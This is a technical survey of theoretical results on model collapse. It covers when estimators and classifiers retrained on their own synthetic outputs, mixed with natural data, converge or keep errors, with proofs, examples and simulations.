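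This case differs from that of the mean because the curvature of the pool's log-likelihood is random and correlated with the pulls. This leaves small errors that do not average out. Their total is of order log(T)·log(dT/δ)/n, and the condition on n keeps it below 1/√n.

Estimating a Gaussian mean with known covariance meets all the assumptions, but estimating the standard deviation as well does not, because the second derivative of the log-likelihood then grows with x². Barzilai and Shamir simulated this second case, along with exponential distributions and a one-parameter beta family, over 100 rounds with batches of 20, 50 or 100. The errors stayed close to those of the first model. In all three families, the first derivative of the log-likelihood has heavier tails than the theorem allows, so the result probably holds more widely than the proof shows.

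### Two families that collapse anyway

But some such conditions are necessary. Barzilai and Shamir also construct two families of distributions that maximum likelihood learns from natural data, but for which it collapses in the loop even though the learner keeps all the data. In both constructions, the true distribution is uniform on [0, 1].

In the simpler one, each distribution has a parameter a between 0 and 1/4 and a location m, and it mixes four uniform distributions:

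| Weight | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | [0, 1] |
| (1 − a)/2 | [0, 1 − 2a] |
| a/4 | [2, 3] |
| a/4 | a spike [m, m + f(a)] somewhere inside [2, 3] |

Setting a = 0 gives the truth. On natural data, the likelihood increases as the upper end of the interval [0, 1 − 2a] approaches the largest observation, so maximum likelihood picks an a of about 1/(2n). This first model is very accurate, since its total variation distance from the truth (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event) equals a. But it gives the interval [2, 3] a probability of about 1/(4n), while the true probability is zero. If the model generates n examples and n is large, the chance that at least one lands in [2, 3] is about 20%.

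One such example ruins the second model. The width f(a) of the spike is 1/39 for a up to 1/10, but less than 128^(−2n) for larger a. Maximum likelihood therefore selects an a above 1/10 and puts the spike on the stray example, because a spike this narrow gives that example a density high enough to outweigh a worse fit to all the others. The distance from the truth then jumps to at least 1/16, however large n is. Natural data never cause this because they never fall in [2, 3].

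This family depends on n, as does the distribution in Amin and colleagues' lower bound for classifiers. The other construction shows the same behaviour in a fixed problem. It uses a chain of intervals [0, 1], [1, 2], [2, 3] and so on. To generate an example, a model starts at the first interval, moves from the j-th to the next with probability a_j, and draws a point from the interval where it stops. In the true distribution, every a_j is zero. The fit to the natural batch sets a_1 to about 1/(2n), so a synthetic example soon lands in [1, 2]. The next fit then makes a_2 positive, so later examples can land in [2, 3]. The pace hardly depends on n, because a chance of order 1/n per example gives a roughly constant chance per batch.

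The same family contains distributions that put half their probability on a spike, and the spikes get narrower further along the chain. Once an example lands far enough along the chain, a distribution with a spike at that example fits the data best, and its distance from the truth is at least 3/8. Larger batches need a narrower spike, which is further along the chain, but Barzilai and Shamir can make the widths shrink so fast that reaching it takes very few extra rounds. For any function φ(n) that increases to infinity, however slowly, there is a family that collapses with probability 1 − δ within a number of rounds proportional to φ(n), with a factor that depends on δ. If φ(n) = log log(n + 1), going from a million to a trillion examples per batch raises this bound by about a quarter.

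These families refute the general claim that keeping earlier data prevents collapse whenever maximum likelihood is consistent, though nobody would fit them in practice. Barzilai and Shamir attribute the failure to a lack of smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters can change the distribution enormously. They think a counterexample without such jumps is unlikely, but they have not proved this, and a gap remains between the conditions for success and those for failure.

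The numerical evidence for the role of smoothness is weak. In the beta family with density θx^(θ−1), the error grew by a factor of 1.25 over 100 rounds at θ = 1 and by 3.27 at θ = 0.1, where the likelihood is less smooth. But −log x has an exponential distribution with rate θ in this family, so changing θ only rescales −log x, and exact maximum likelihood should give the same factor for both. The larger factor more likely comes from the numerical optimiser or chance.

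Barzilai and Shamir also suggest that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, since the usual output layer never gives any outcome a probability of zero. The assumption about Fisher information is harder to accept. In many networks, one can scale up the weights leading into a unit and scale down those leading out of it without changing the output, so the Fisher information is zero in that direction.

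### When the samples do not match the fit

The argument for accumulation also needs the synthetic examples to come from exactly the distribution that the learner fitted. Otherwise the pull of each new batch no longer averages zero. Diffusion samplers that stop early break this condition, as do language models that generate text with a preference for likely words. Suppose that a generator's output is off by a constant b from the fitted mean. Each round then adds b/t to the pooled estimate as well as the noise, and the total bias after t rounds is

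b·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t).

The bias grows like the logarithm of t, without limit. It is about 4.2b after 100 rounds and 8.8b after 10,000. The drift is slow, but keeping the earlier data does not stop it, and larger batches do not reduce it. If a share 1 − α of each new batch were natural, the bias would level off at αb/(1 − α).

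## The case that means converge whenever natural data keeps arriving

If the generator's samples match the fitted model on average, an accumulating learner's estimate of a mean converges to the truth as t → ∞, with the batch size fixed and any constant synthetic share below 1. Amin and colleagues proved this in January 2026 with hardly any assumptions about the data's distribution. Other work from 2026 concerns how small the natural share can become before convergence fails, and whether the result extends to covariances, to whole distributions and to learners that train on one another's outputs.

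### The proof for a mean

Let X_t be the average of the batch that arrives in round t, and Y_t the average of the whole pool, which is the ERM estimate. The model of Amin and colleagues is

X₁ = μ + U₁,

X_t = αY_{t−1} + (1 − α)μ + U_t for t ≥ 2,

Y_t = (X₁ + … + X_t)/t,

where U_t is the sampling noise in one batch's average. It has mean zero and variance V, and it is independent of everything that happened in earlier rounds.

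We can show by induction that the estimate is unbiased. X₁ has expectation μ, and so does Y₁. If Y_{t−1} has expectation μ, then X_t has expectation αμ + (1 − α)μ = μ, and so does Y_t, because it is an average of t quantities that all have expectation μ.

For the variance, recall that refitting multiplies the old error by (t − 1 + α)/t. The new batch's noise enters with weight 1/t, so

Y_t − μ = ((t − 1 + α)/t)·(Y_{t−1} − μ) + U_t/t.

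The two terms on the right are independent, so their variances add:

Var(Y_t) = ((t − 1 + α)/t)²·Var(Y_{t−1}) + V/t².

At α = 0 this gives the usual V/t, and at α = 1 it gives π²V/6, the limit for a stream with no new natural data.

Between these extremes, the factor that multiplies the old error is 1 − (1 − α)/t. Each round therefore removes a fraction (1 − α)/t of whatever error the pool already has. These fractions shrink, but their sum is 1 − α times 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), the part of an error from round s that remains in round t is at most

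exp(−(1 − α)·(1/(s + 1) + … + 1/t)),

and this tends to zero as t grows. New noise keeps coming in, but the variances V/t² have a finite sum. So for any tolerance there is a round s after which all further noise together adds less variance than the tolerance, while the later rounds wipe out everything that was in the pool at round s. The variance of Y_t therefore tends to zero.

The argument holds at α = 0.99 as well as at α = 0.5, but convergence can be extremely slow. After 100 rounds, 1% of the first batch's error remains in an all-natural pool, compared with 11% at α = 0.5 and 66% at α = 0.9.

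The result holds for a distribution of any shape, and the noise variance can change as long as it stays below some bound. The result therefore covers word frequencies, because a word's frequency is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the word occurs and 0 when it does not. A learner that accumulates its data and receives a fixed share of natural text recovers the true frequency of every word, including words missing from the first batch.

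### How far the natural share can fall

The Gaussian loop that Turgeman and Tirer analysed in November 2026 allows the natural share to shrink over time. Let N_t be the number of examples in the pool at round t, n_b(t) the size of the next batch and α_t that batch's synthetic share, so that N_{t+1} = N_t + n_b(t). They prove that the estimates converge as t → ∞ if and only if the sum over all rounds of

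(1 − α_t) · n_b(t)/N_{t+1}

is infinite. The factor 1 − α_t is the natural share of the new batch, and n_b(t)/N_{t+1} is the batch's share of the enlarged pool. Their product is the fraction of the pool that consists of newly arrived natural data. If a batch of 100 examples joins a pool of 900 and 20 of the new examples are natural, the product is 2%.

The proof follows the one for constant α. Each new batch multiplies the old error of the mean, on average, by 1 minus this product. If the products have an infinite sum, the multipliers drive any old error to zero. If the sum is finite, a positive fraction of the first batch's error remains permanently. The noise from a new batch adds variance of at most (n_b(t)/N_{t+1}²)Σ, which is less than (1/N_t − 1/N_{t+1})Σ. When these bounds are summed over all rounds, the terms cancel in pairs and the total is at most Σ/N₁ whatever the batch sizes,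 so noise never determines whether the mean converges.

Any constant natural share above zero meets the condition, even if the batches are very uneven, because the fractions n_b(t)/N_{t+1} always have an infinite sum when the pool grows without limit. With equal batches, n_b(t)/N_{t+1} is about 1/t, so the sum of (1 − α_t)/t must be infinite. This holds for a natural share that falls like 1/ln t, because the sum of 1/(t·ln t) grows like ln ln t, very slowly but without limit, but not for one that falls like 1/√t, because the sum of 1/t^1.5 is finite.

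The table gives calculations for four of these cases, with a first batch of 20 examples and later batches of 10, the sizes Turgeman and Tirer use in their simulation. After 100,000 rounds, a million examples have arrived since the first batch.

| Natural share of the new batch | Natural examples among the million | Sum | First batch's error still in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ln ln(t + 16) | 430,000 | infinite | 0.1%, still falling |
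| 1/ln(t + 2) | 96,000 | infinite | 7%, still falling |
| 1/√t | 6,300 | finite | 19%, permanent |
| 1/t | 120 | finite | 43%, permanent |

In all four cases the number of natural examples grows without limit, so a learner that could identify them would converge every time. ERM fails in the last two because it weights all examples equally, and the pool grows too fast for the few new natural ones to shift its average. Natural data must therefore keep arriving in sufficient proportion to the pool, so it is not quite true that means converge whenever natural data keep arriving.

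The boundary lies close to 1/ln t. A share of 1/(ln t)² falls too fast, although it falls more slowly than any power of t. The boundary also depends on batch sizes. If every batch doubles the pool, n_b(t)/N_{t+1} is always one half, and a natural share of 1/t is enough. But the pool then has about 2^t times its original size, so 1/t is again roughly one over the logarithm of the pool's size, which makes the learner's total amount of data a better measure than the number of times it has retrained.

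### Who proved what

Amin and colleagues analysed mean estimation by a learner that accumulates fresh natural data and generated data without distinguishing them. Their analysis covers any distribution with a finite variance, but only with a constant synthetic share and equal batches. Turgeman and Tirer, whose paper appeared ten months later, in November, write that they knew of no earlier analysis of such a learner. The new parts of their paper are the treatment of the covariance and a necessary and sufficient condition for when shares and batch sizes vary.

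The series also appeared before November, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (July 2026). That paper studies models that predict an output from a context, as language models do, and assumes that each model exactly reproduces the conditional distribution of its pool. Adding the model's own output therefore leaves that distribution unchanged. Only new natural data move the model, and each addition multiplies its distance from the truth by 1 minus the new natural data's share of the enlarged pool. The distance tends to zero exactly when the sum of these shares is infinite. This result covers much more than Gaussians, but it assumes no sampling noise. It also requires natural and synthetic examples to have the same distribution of contexts, since otherwise the mixture would differ between contexts.

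### Why the fitted covariance is too small

A Gaussian fit has a second parameter, and maximum likelihood underestimates it. In one dimension, let m be the fitted mean, s² the fitted variance and σ² the true variance. The average squared distance of the data from m is always smaller than their average squared distance from μ, by exactly (m − μ)². Turgeman and Tirer show that in expectation

E[s²] = σ² − Var(m)

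in every round and for any mixture of natural and synthetic data. In several dimensions the same formula holds with covariance matrices in place of variances.

The bias does not compound, even though each model is too narrow and generates data for the next, because the model's samples are also off-centre. A synthetic example has an expected squared distance from the true mean of s² + (m − μ)². By the formula above, this averages σ² − Var(m) + Var(m) = σ², the same as for a natural example. Every new batch therefore has the right average spread around μ, and the only remaining bias comes from measuring spread around m instead.

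In the fully synthetic replacement loop, the same identity explains why the fitted variance vanishes as the variance of the mean approaches σ². But an accumulating learner's mean has a variance of at most 2σ²/N₁, where N₁ is the size of the first batch. With 20 initial examples, the learner's average fitted variance starts 5% below σ² and never falls more than 10% below it, even if no more natural data arrive.

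This ties the convergence of the covariance to that of the mean. If the sum in the criterion is finite, Var(m) stays above zero and so does the bias. If the sum is infinite, the bias vanishes, and the random error of the covariance shrinks by a recursion with the same multipliers as the mean. Turgeman and Tirer also measure the gap between the fitted and true distributions by the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For Gaussians, this is the squared error of the mean plus a term that the error of the covariance controls, so its expected value also goes to zero when the sum is infinite.

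The recursion for the mean treats the noise variance V as constant, and the formula also shows the effect of this simplification. In the Gaussian loop, the expected variance of a new example, given the current fit, is σ² − α²·Var(m). Synthetic data are therefore slightly less noisy than natural data on average, so holding V at its natural level is conservative.

### The simulation

Turgeman and Tirer simulated a four-dimensional Gaussian for 100,000 rounds and averaged over 20,000 independent runs, or 10,000 for the Wasserstein distance, which takes longer to compute. They tried fifteen constant synthetic shares from 0 to 1 and the four shrinking natural shares in the table.

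The errors of the mean, the covariance and the fitted distribution fell at every constant share below 1 and levelled off at α = 1. When the share shrank as 1/√t or 1/t, the errors approached positive limits, while with the two logarithmic shares they were still falling at the end, as the theorem predicts.

In its first few rounds, a process that converges can easily look like one that collapses. When the synthetic share is above about 0.65, the squared error of the mean first rises, by 25% at α = 0.9 and by 62% at α = 0.99, and then falls. In a fully synthetic stream it rises by 74% and stays there. At α = 0.99, even 100,000 rounds were too few to bring the error close to zero, so the evidence for convergence in that case comes from the proof, not the simulation.

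### Distributions that are not Gaussian

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, look for a theorem that does not depend on the type of model. Their learner accumulates equal batches with a constant synthetic share α, and they make two assumptions:

- From n independent examples, the learner gets within M·n^(−p) of the distribution that produced them. The same constants M and p must apply to every distribution in some class, and the class must contain all mixtures of its members.
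- The distance is convex, meaning that the distance to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances to its parts. Total variation and Wasserstein distances both qualify.

They conclude that the learner's distance from the truth goes to zero as t → ∞ for every α below 1, at a rate set by the smaller of p and the share of natural data, 1 − α.

The proof splits the error into two distances, one from the new fit to the mixture of distributions that produced the pool, and one from that mixture to the truth. The first assumption bounds the first distance. The natural part of the pool adds nothing to the second, so by convexity the second is at most about α times the average error of the past models. If this were the only error, adding each new model would shrink that average by a fraction of about (1 − α)/t or more, as in the recursion for the mean.

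The weak point is the bound on the distance between the fit and the mixture. Wang and colleagues treat the pool as an independent sample from the mixture, but the early examples shaped the models that generated the later ones, so a guarantee for independent samples does not automatically apply. The conclusion is still plausible. For p = 1/2, the usual rate for a mean, it agrees up to logarithmic factors with what Amin and colleagues derive without treating the pool as an independent sample. Wang and colleagues also ran simulations on a mixture of two Gaussians, with 50 natural examples in each of 2,000 rounds and natural shares from 10% to 100%. The errors of three kinds of learner fell at rates broadly in line with the theorem.

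The requirement about mixtures excludes learners that can only fit Gaussians, because a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not Gaussian. The theorem therefore does not include Turgeman and Tirer's result as a special case. It suits flexible estimators, such as kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of probability on every example. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that methods based on likelihood, cross-entropy or relative entropy do not directly meet their assumptions. Relative entropy, for instance, violates the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to split the error. This gap is substantial because language models train on cross-entropy.

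The same paper considers unrepresentative natural data. If the data always come from the same biased source, the learner converges to that source's biased distribution. If the bias of the incoming data shrinks like a power of t, for example because collection improves, the learner still converges to the truth despite the biased early data and the models trained on them.

### Learners that train on one another

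In all these models there is a single learner, and the only synthetic data it trains on is its own past output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents a group of learners as a directed graph, with an arrow from one learner to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Natural sources and models that no longer change have no incoming arrows, and the paper calls them stable. In each round, all the other learners train on new data from the nodes that point to them and discard their old data.

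In Wu and colleagues' definition of model collapse, a learner collapses if its risk, divided by the risk it would have with equally many natural examples, grows without limit over the rounds. They prove that whether a learner collapses depends only on the graph. It collapses if and only if no stable source can reach it, even through intermediaries, or it receives data, directly or indirectly, from a learner that no stable source can reach.

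Access to natural data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding collapse. A learner can train only on synthetic data and avoid collapse if all of that data traces back to stable sources. Now suppose three learners train only on one another, and a fourth gets 99% of its data from nature and 1% from one of the three. The estimates of the three follow a random walk, with a variance that grows in proportion to t. The fourth inherits this variance multiplied by 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, which is negligible for thousands of rounds but grows without limit. Adding a single arrow can also affect a whole group. If a frozen model that teaches several others starts to learn from one of its students, it stops being a stable source, and the entire group may collapse.

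A loop can avoid collapse in this sense without converging. For example, in a replacement loop with a fixed share of natural data in every batch, the ratio is bounded, but the error never goes to zero if the batch size is fixed.

For linear regression, the theorem covers t → ∞ and requires that:

- every source supplies at least a fixed fraction of the data of each learner it feeds;
- batch sizes grow more slowly than t;
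- the noise variance stays between two positive bounds, and the inputs are varied enough for stable least-squares fits;
- for the learners that escape collapse, no learner would be vastly worse than the others if all had natural data.

For other kinds of ERM, such as logistic regression, Wu and colleagues let all the batch sizes go to infinity together. They assume that the loss is smooth, the model is correctly specified, and the expected loss has its only minimum at the true parameter. Under these assumptions, the estimate after any fixed number of rounds converges to the true parameter, even for learners that eventually collapse over more rounds.

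An accumulating learner fits awkwardly into this framework, as a chain with a separate node for each past version of the model. The graph then grows with the number of rounds, but the theorem for regression assumes a fixed graph as t goes to infinity.

For means, though, the recursion for one accumulating learner extends to a group. If all batches have the same size and every learner gets a natural share of at least 1 − α, each round multiplies the largest inherited error in the group by at most 1 − (1 − α)/t, so all the estimates converge, whoever supplies the rest of the data. With accumulation, the three isolated learners in the example would have bounded errors and gradually converge to the same wrong value. The fourth learner, which gets 1% of its data from one of them, would end up with 1% of their error.

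## The case that classifiers can keep an early mistake for ever

Estimates of a mean converge as long as every batch contains a constant share of natural data, however small, but classifiers need more. Amin and colleagues prove that when the synthetic share α exceeds one half, ERM can keep repeating a mistake from its first batch for ever. Their example is realizable and uses thresholds on a line, so the failure is not due to noisy natural labels or a badly chosen class. When α is below one half, ERM converges to the true concept in the realizable case for any class with finite VC dimension.

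### A mistake at one rare point

The distribution D in the example has three points, −1, 0 and +1. The middle point has probability 1/n, where n is the batch size, and the two outer points share the rest equally. The class contains thresholds in both directions, so either side of the cut can be positive, and its VC dimension is 2. The true concept labels −1 negative and both 0 and +1 positive.

The first batch contains n natural examples. It misses the middle point with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 1/4 for n = 2 and approaches 37% as n grows. If the batch contains both outer points but not the middle one, the true concept fits it perfectly, and so does a classifier that labels the middle point negative. Amin and colleagues assume that ERM then puts the cut halfway between the outer points, and that a point exactly on the cut gets the negative label. The first classifier therefore mislabels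 the middle point, which gives it an error of 1/n. This convention is not essential, because a learner that broke the tie at random would still make the mistake in half of these runs.

The first classifier is right at the outer points, so natural and synthetic labels agree there. At the middle point, natural labels are positive and synthetic labels are negative. The cut can go on either side of the middle point without misclassifying an outer point, so ERM in effect gives the middle point its majority label in the pool.

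### The vote as a random walk

Let W be the number of wrong labels at the middle point minus the number of right ones. While the classifier is wrong there, each new example at that point raises W by 1 with probability α and lowers it by 1 with probability 1 − α. The classifier stays wrong after a round if W is positive when the learner refits.

A short calculation gives the probability that W stays positive for ever. Let q be the probability that a walk now at 1 ever reaches 0. The next step goes to 0 with probability 1 − α, or to 2 with probability α. From 2 the walk has to drop by one level twice, which has probability q². Hence

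q = (1 − α) + αq²,

which has the solutions q = 1 and q = (1 − α)/α. For α above one half the walk drifts upwards and may never come back, so the smaller solution is the right one. The mistake lasts from the start if the first step goes up and the walk never returns to 0. The probability of this is

α · (1 − (1 − α)/α) = 2α − 1.

Amin and colleagues prove only that the probability is positive, which is enough for their theorem. The exact value is a standard result about random walks. The probability is zero when α is at most one half.

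If W is negative at the end of some round, ERM labels the middle point correctly. From then on both sources label it correctly too, so W can only fall and the mistake never returns in this example. In larger classes a mistake can return, because a classifier's predictions at different points depend on one another, and wrong labels at some points can make ERM mislabel a point it had already got right.

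### How large the permanent error is

The chance that the first batch contains both outer points and misses the middle one is at least 1/8. The draws in later rounds are independent of the first batch, so this chance multiplies 2α − 1, and the mistake costs 1/n. As t → ∞ with n fixed, the expected error therefore stays at or above

(2α − 1)/(8n).

With n = 100 and α = 0.75, the bound is 0.000625. It includes a factor of 1/8 for a chance that is exactly 1/8 when n = 2 but 0.366 when n = 100. Using 0.366 instead gives a direct estimate of 0.366 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.0018. This is still a little low, because ERM refits only at the end of a batch, so W can fall to zero or below and climb back without affecting the classifier. Counting such runs raises the estimate to at most about 0.0027.

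| Synthetic share α | Chance that W stays positive | Theorem's bound, n = 100 | Direct estimate, n = 100 | Direct estimate, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.00013 | 0.00037 | 0.0000037 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.00063 | 0.0018 | 0.000018 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0013 | 0.0037 | 0.000037 |

The last row also gives the expected error after the first batch, because with α = 1 later batches never correct the error. The permanent error is of the same order as the first batch's error, which is why it shrinks as batches get larger. The error doesn't grow from round to round, so this is not model collapse in the sense of unbounded error. But the learner loses the benefit of later data. With natural data alone, the chance that ten batches of 100 all miss the middle point is about 4 in 100,000.

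Giving the middle point a probability of 1/n makes the example nearly as bad as possible. For a point of probability p, the direct estimate is p(1 − p)ⁿ(2α − 1), which is largest when p is close to 1/n. A mistake at a much rarer point adds little to the error, and the first batch seldom misses a much more common point. If p stays at 1% and n rises from 100 to 1,000, the estimate at α = 0.75 drops from 0.0018 to about 0.0000002. The distribution in the proof therefore changes with n.

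A rough calculation suggests, however, that one fixed distribution can leave an error of order 1/n at every batch size n. Suppose the points are spread evenly over an interval and the learner has to find a threshold. The nearest examples in the first batch lie about 1/n from the true threshold, and the fitted threshold lands between them. If earlier models supply more than half of the later labels, most new labels between the true and fitted thresholds are wrong and agree with the fitted one. The fitted threshold can still move in round t if a new example lands in the small gap around it, but the chance of that is of order 1/t and the move is of order 1/(nt). Over all rounds the expected moves add up to order 1/n, which is comparable with the original error, so with positive probability the fitted threshold never reaches the true one.

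The failure also requires only that the class contain two classifiers that agree at one point and disagree at another. Suppose the second point has probability 1/n and the first has the rest. A first batch that misses the second point looks the same whichever classifier is the true concept. Whatever rule the learner uses to break ties, for at least one of the two true concepts it is then wrong at the second point at least half the time, and the random walk can keep that mistake for ever.

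Discarding old data prevents the mistake from becoming permanent but raises the average error. When a replacing learner with n = 100 and α = 0.75 is wrong at the middle point, it has about an 11% chance per round of drawing a batch with more right than wrong labels for that point. When it is right, it has a 37% chance of drawing a batch without the middle point and going back to the wrong default. If exact ties also go to the wrong label, it is wrong about three quarters of the time, and its average error is about 0.0076. The accumulating learner's error is roughly a third of that.

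### Below one half, the true concept always gains

The probability of a wrong label is α where the last classifier f_{t−1} errs and zero elsewhere. So when α is below one half, the true concept f* has the lowest expected error on every new batch, however bad f_{t−1} was.

Compare f* with any rival f whose error rate is L(f). Where the two agree they have the same loss. Where they differ, f disagrees with every right label and f* with every wrong one, so the expected difference in their losses is 1 − 2α if f_{t−1} errs there and 1 if it does not. Averaged over D, the expected loss of f on the new batch exceeds that of f* by

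L(f) − 2α · Pr[f and f_{t−1} both err] ≥ (1 − 2α)·L(f).

With α = 0.4, a rival with 10% error disagrees with the new labels at least two percentage points more often than f* does. This happens in every round, so the expected lead of f* grows in proportion to the number of examples, while chance fluctuations grow only in proportion to the square root of that number.

This calculation treats one rival at a time, but ERM searches the whole class and could find a rival that fits the sample well by chance. On natural data, a uniform-convergence theorem rules this out by bounding the fluctuations of all classifiers at once. The usual theorems assume independent examples, but in the loop the labels depend on classifiers that the learner fitted to earlier examples.

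Sloan's theorem about adversarial labels fills this gap. The survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) states and proves it. In Sloan's model, an adversary gains control of each label with a fixed probability below one half, independently of the point, and can choose the label based on all earlier examples. The loop is a special case in which the adversary's labels, a share α of the total, come from the learner's latest classifier.

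The proof compares the pool with a worse one in which every synthetic label is wrong. The worse pool is an independent sample with random flips at rate α, so by Angluin and Laird's result, with high probability f* disagrees with fewer of its labels than any classifier whose error is ε or more. Correcting the synthetic labels at the points where the last classifier was right turns the worse pool back into the actual one. Each correction removes one disagreement for f* and at most one for any other classifier. The difference in disagreements therefore never shrinks, and ERM still rejects every classifier with error ε or more.

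For a finite class F, the theorem needs

2·ln(2|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2α)²)

examples in total to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the same number as for random flips. In the earlier case of a thousand rules, it rises from about 13,000 at α = 0.3 to about 212,000 at α = 0.45. Only the total matters, so the error tends to zero as t → ∞ even if the batches are small.

Diochnos states the theorem for finite classes, but the step that corrects the labels works for a class of any size. According to the survey, a term based on the VC dimension can replace ln|F| when the flips are random. Together, these two results imply convergence for every class with finite VC dimension.

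We can also handle the dependent labels directly. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (Wu and Szpankowski, 2026) studies independent points whose labels an adversary may choose after seeing all the points. It proves that there is a finite collection of prediction rules such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class agrees with some rule in the collection on all T points. The logarithm of the collection's size is at most 7d(1 + ln T) + ln(1/δ) + ln 3. A uniform-convergence proof then only has to control the fluctuations of these finitely many rules, which martingale bounds can do without assuming independent labels.

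Both routes assume that synthetic labels are equally common everywhere. In an example from the same survey by Diochnos, an adversary that chooses which labels to corrupt can force an error of ε by changing only slightly more than a share ε/2 of them, because the corrupted labels can then outnumber the correct ones in a region that contains a share ε of the points. Something similar can happen in the loop without an adversary. Suppose that 5% of all labels are synthetic, but all of them fall in a region with 8% of the points. The synthetic share there is 62.5%, and an early mistake in that region can last for ever. The synthetic share therefore has to stay below one half at the points where the classifier errs, and a low average over the whole dataset doesn't guarantee this.

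### Above one half and exactly at it

When a wrong classifier g supplies more than half of the labels in a batch, it fits the batch better on average than the true concept f* does. If g has error rate L(g) and supplies a share α of the labels, it disagrees on average with a fraction (1 − α)·L(g) of them, and f* disagrees with a fraction α·L(g). For example, if L(g) is 1% and α is 0.75, g disagrees with 0.25% of the labels on average and f* with 0.75%.

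The natural first batch does not offset this. In the realizable case, ERM's first classifier and f* both fit that batch perfectly. After that, f* makes on average (2α − 1)·L(g) more errors per example than g for as long as ERM keeps g. Mistakes can still disappear by chance, especially early on, when the pool holds few labels at the points concerned, and ERM may correct only some of them.

The same risk exists in semi-supervised learning, where a model trained on a small labelled set labels further training data. Diochnos points out that such a model can be systematically biased in parts of the domain, where more than half of its labels can be wrong even if its overall error is low.

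Flipping each label with probability 1/2 makes learning impossible, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains. The loop at α = 1/2 is less harmful because labels are wrong with probability 1/2 only at points where the last classifier errs, and all other labels are correct.

In the three-point example, W then becomes a random walk with no drift. It eventually goes below zero with probability one, and because recovery is permanent, the expected error tends to zero as t → ∞. But if ties go to the wrong label, the chance that a run that started wrong is still wrong after t rounds falls slowly, roughly like 1/√t, so it is about 10% after 100 rounds and 1% after 10,000.

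For other classes, neither argument settles what happens at α = 1/2, because the lower bound (2α − 1)/(8n) and the guaranteed lead (1 − 2α)·L(f) are both zero there. General bounds on ERM do not help either. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* shows that even when labels at some points are coin tosses, ERM's expected loss on N independent noisy labels comes within order √(d/N) of the best possible. But at those points the right and wrong answers have the same expected loss, so this result does not bound the true error.

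### Why an average recovers and a vote may not

The mean and the classifier receive the same kind of feedback but respond differently when natural data are in the minority. Suppose a learner estimates the probability of a positive label at the middle point from the share of positive labels in the pool, instead of voting there. It draws each synthetic label at random with that probability. It is then estimating a mean, so its estimate converges to the truth for every α below 1.

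Suppose that α is 0.75, the first label at the point is wrong, and the learner refits after each new example there. By the recursion for means, the k-th example multiplies the expected share of wrong labels by (k − 1 + α)/k. The expected share falls below one half at the 23rd example, to 34% after 100 examples, and to 11% after 10,000. If the learner votes instead and the mistake survives, the share of wrong labels tends to 75%.

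Each natural label moves an average slightly, which makes the next synthetic labels slightly more accurate. A majority vote doesn't change until the natural labels form a majority, so until then the synthetic labels stay as wrong as before. This insensitivity was an advantage when a fixed old model supplied less than half of the labels, but it preserves the mistake when the learner itself supplies more than half.

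### Noisy labels and imperfect classes

The threshold of one half depends on natural labels that are always right. If natural labels flip at random at a rate η, the chance of a wrong label at a point where the classifier errs rises from α to α + (1 − α)η. This is below one half only if

α < (1 − 2η)/(2 − 2η).

With 20% of natural labels flipped, the limit is 37.5%. Below that limit, Sloan's theorem still gives convergence, because we can count the flipped natural labels among those the adversary controls. Recovery is no longer strictly permanent, since some wrong labels keep arriving at points the classifier gets right. These labels become less likely to win the vote as the pool grows.

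If no classifier in the class is perfect, a synthetic share well below one half can be enough to preserve a mistake. Amin and colleagues leave this case open, but a class of two classifiers shows it. Suppose the better one errs on 10% of natural labels and the worse one on 11%, and they give different answers at 15% of the points. If the worse one supplies the synthetic labels, a share α of the batch, then the natural labels add 0.01·(1 − α) more to its error than to the better one's, and the synthetic labels add 0.15·α more to the better one's error. The worse classifier therefore has the lower error on the batch when α exceeds 0.01/0.16, or 6.25%.

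In general, the limit is E/(E + Δ), where E is the extra error of the worse classifier and Δ is the share of points on which the two classifiers disagree. In the realizable case E equals Δ, so the limit is one half. When two classifiers are almost equally accurate but make different mistakes, E is much smaller than Δ and the limit is close to zero.

This matters only if the worse classifier makes fewer errors than the better one on the first batch. That happens about a third of the time with 100 natural examples, but only about 0.5% of the time with 10,000. When it does, ERM starts with the worse classifier and, above the limit, has a positive probability of keeping it for ever. The permanent loss is at most one percentage point of error, the difference between the two classifiers.

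## The case for replacing empirical risk minimisation with another method

ERM weights all labels equally, so it can keep an early mistake forever, even though natural labels that contradict the mistake keep arriving as long as α is below 1. Amin and colleagues prove that other methods converge to the true concept for every α below 1 and every class with finite VC dimension. Unlike ERM, these methods take into account which batch each example came from and which model supplied that batch's synthetic part. When estimating means, ERM does converge, but using the same information can make convergence much faster.

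### Giving the first batch more weight

The first batch is the only one the learner knows to be entirely natural. Amin and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the batch averages, with a weight of 1 for the first batch and 1 − α for each later batch. This is the same as running ERM on a pool that contains 1/(1 − α) copies of the first batch, or ten copies at α = 0.9.

At α = 1 the weighted scheme ignores every batch after the first, so its variance stays at V (the noise variance of one batch's average), while ERM's rises towards 1.64V. Both variances change continuously with α, so at any given round t after the first, the weighted estimate also has lower variance than ERM's when α is close enough to 1. The proof fixes t before choosing the threshold for α, so the threshold may depend on t.

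The gain is modest. At α = 0.9 and t = 10,000, the variance is 0.28V, compared with 0.31V for ERM. This gap of about 10% doesn't widen with more rounds, because later batches still pull the estimate towards its own past values.

### Subtracting the old estimate

The average of a new batch is αY_{t−1} + (1 − α)μ plus noise. The learner released Y_{t−1} itself, so if it also knows α, it can subtract the synthetic part and rescale the rest:

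Z_t = (X_t − αY_{t−1})/(1 − α) = μ + U_t/(1 − α).

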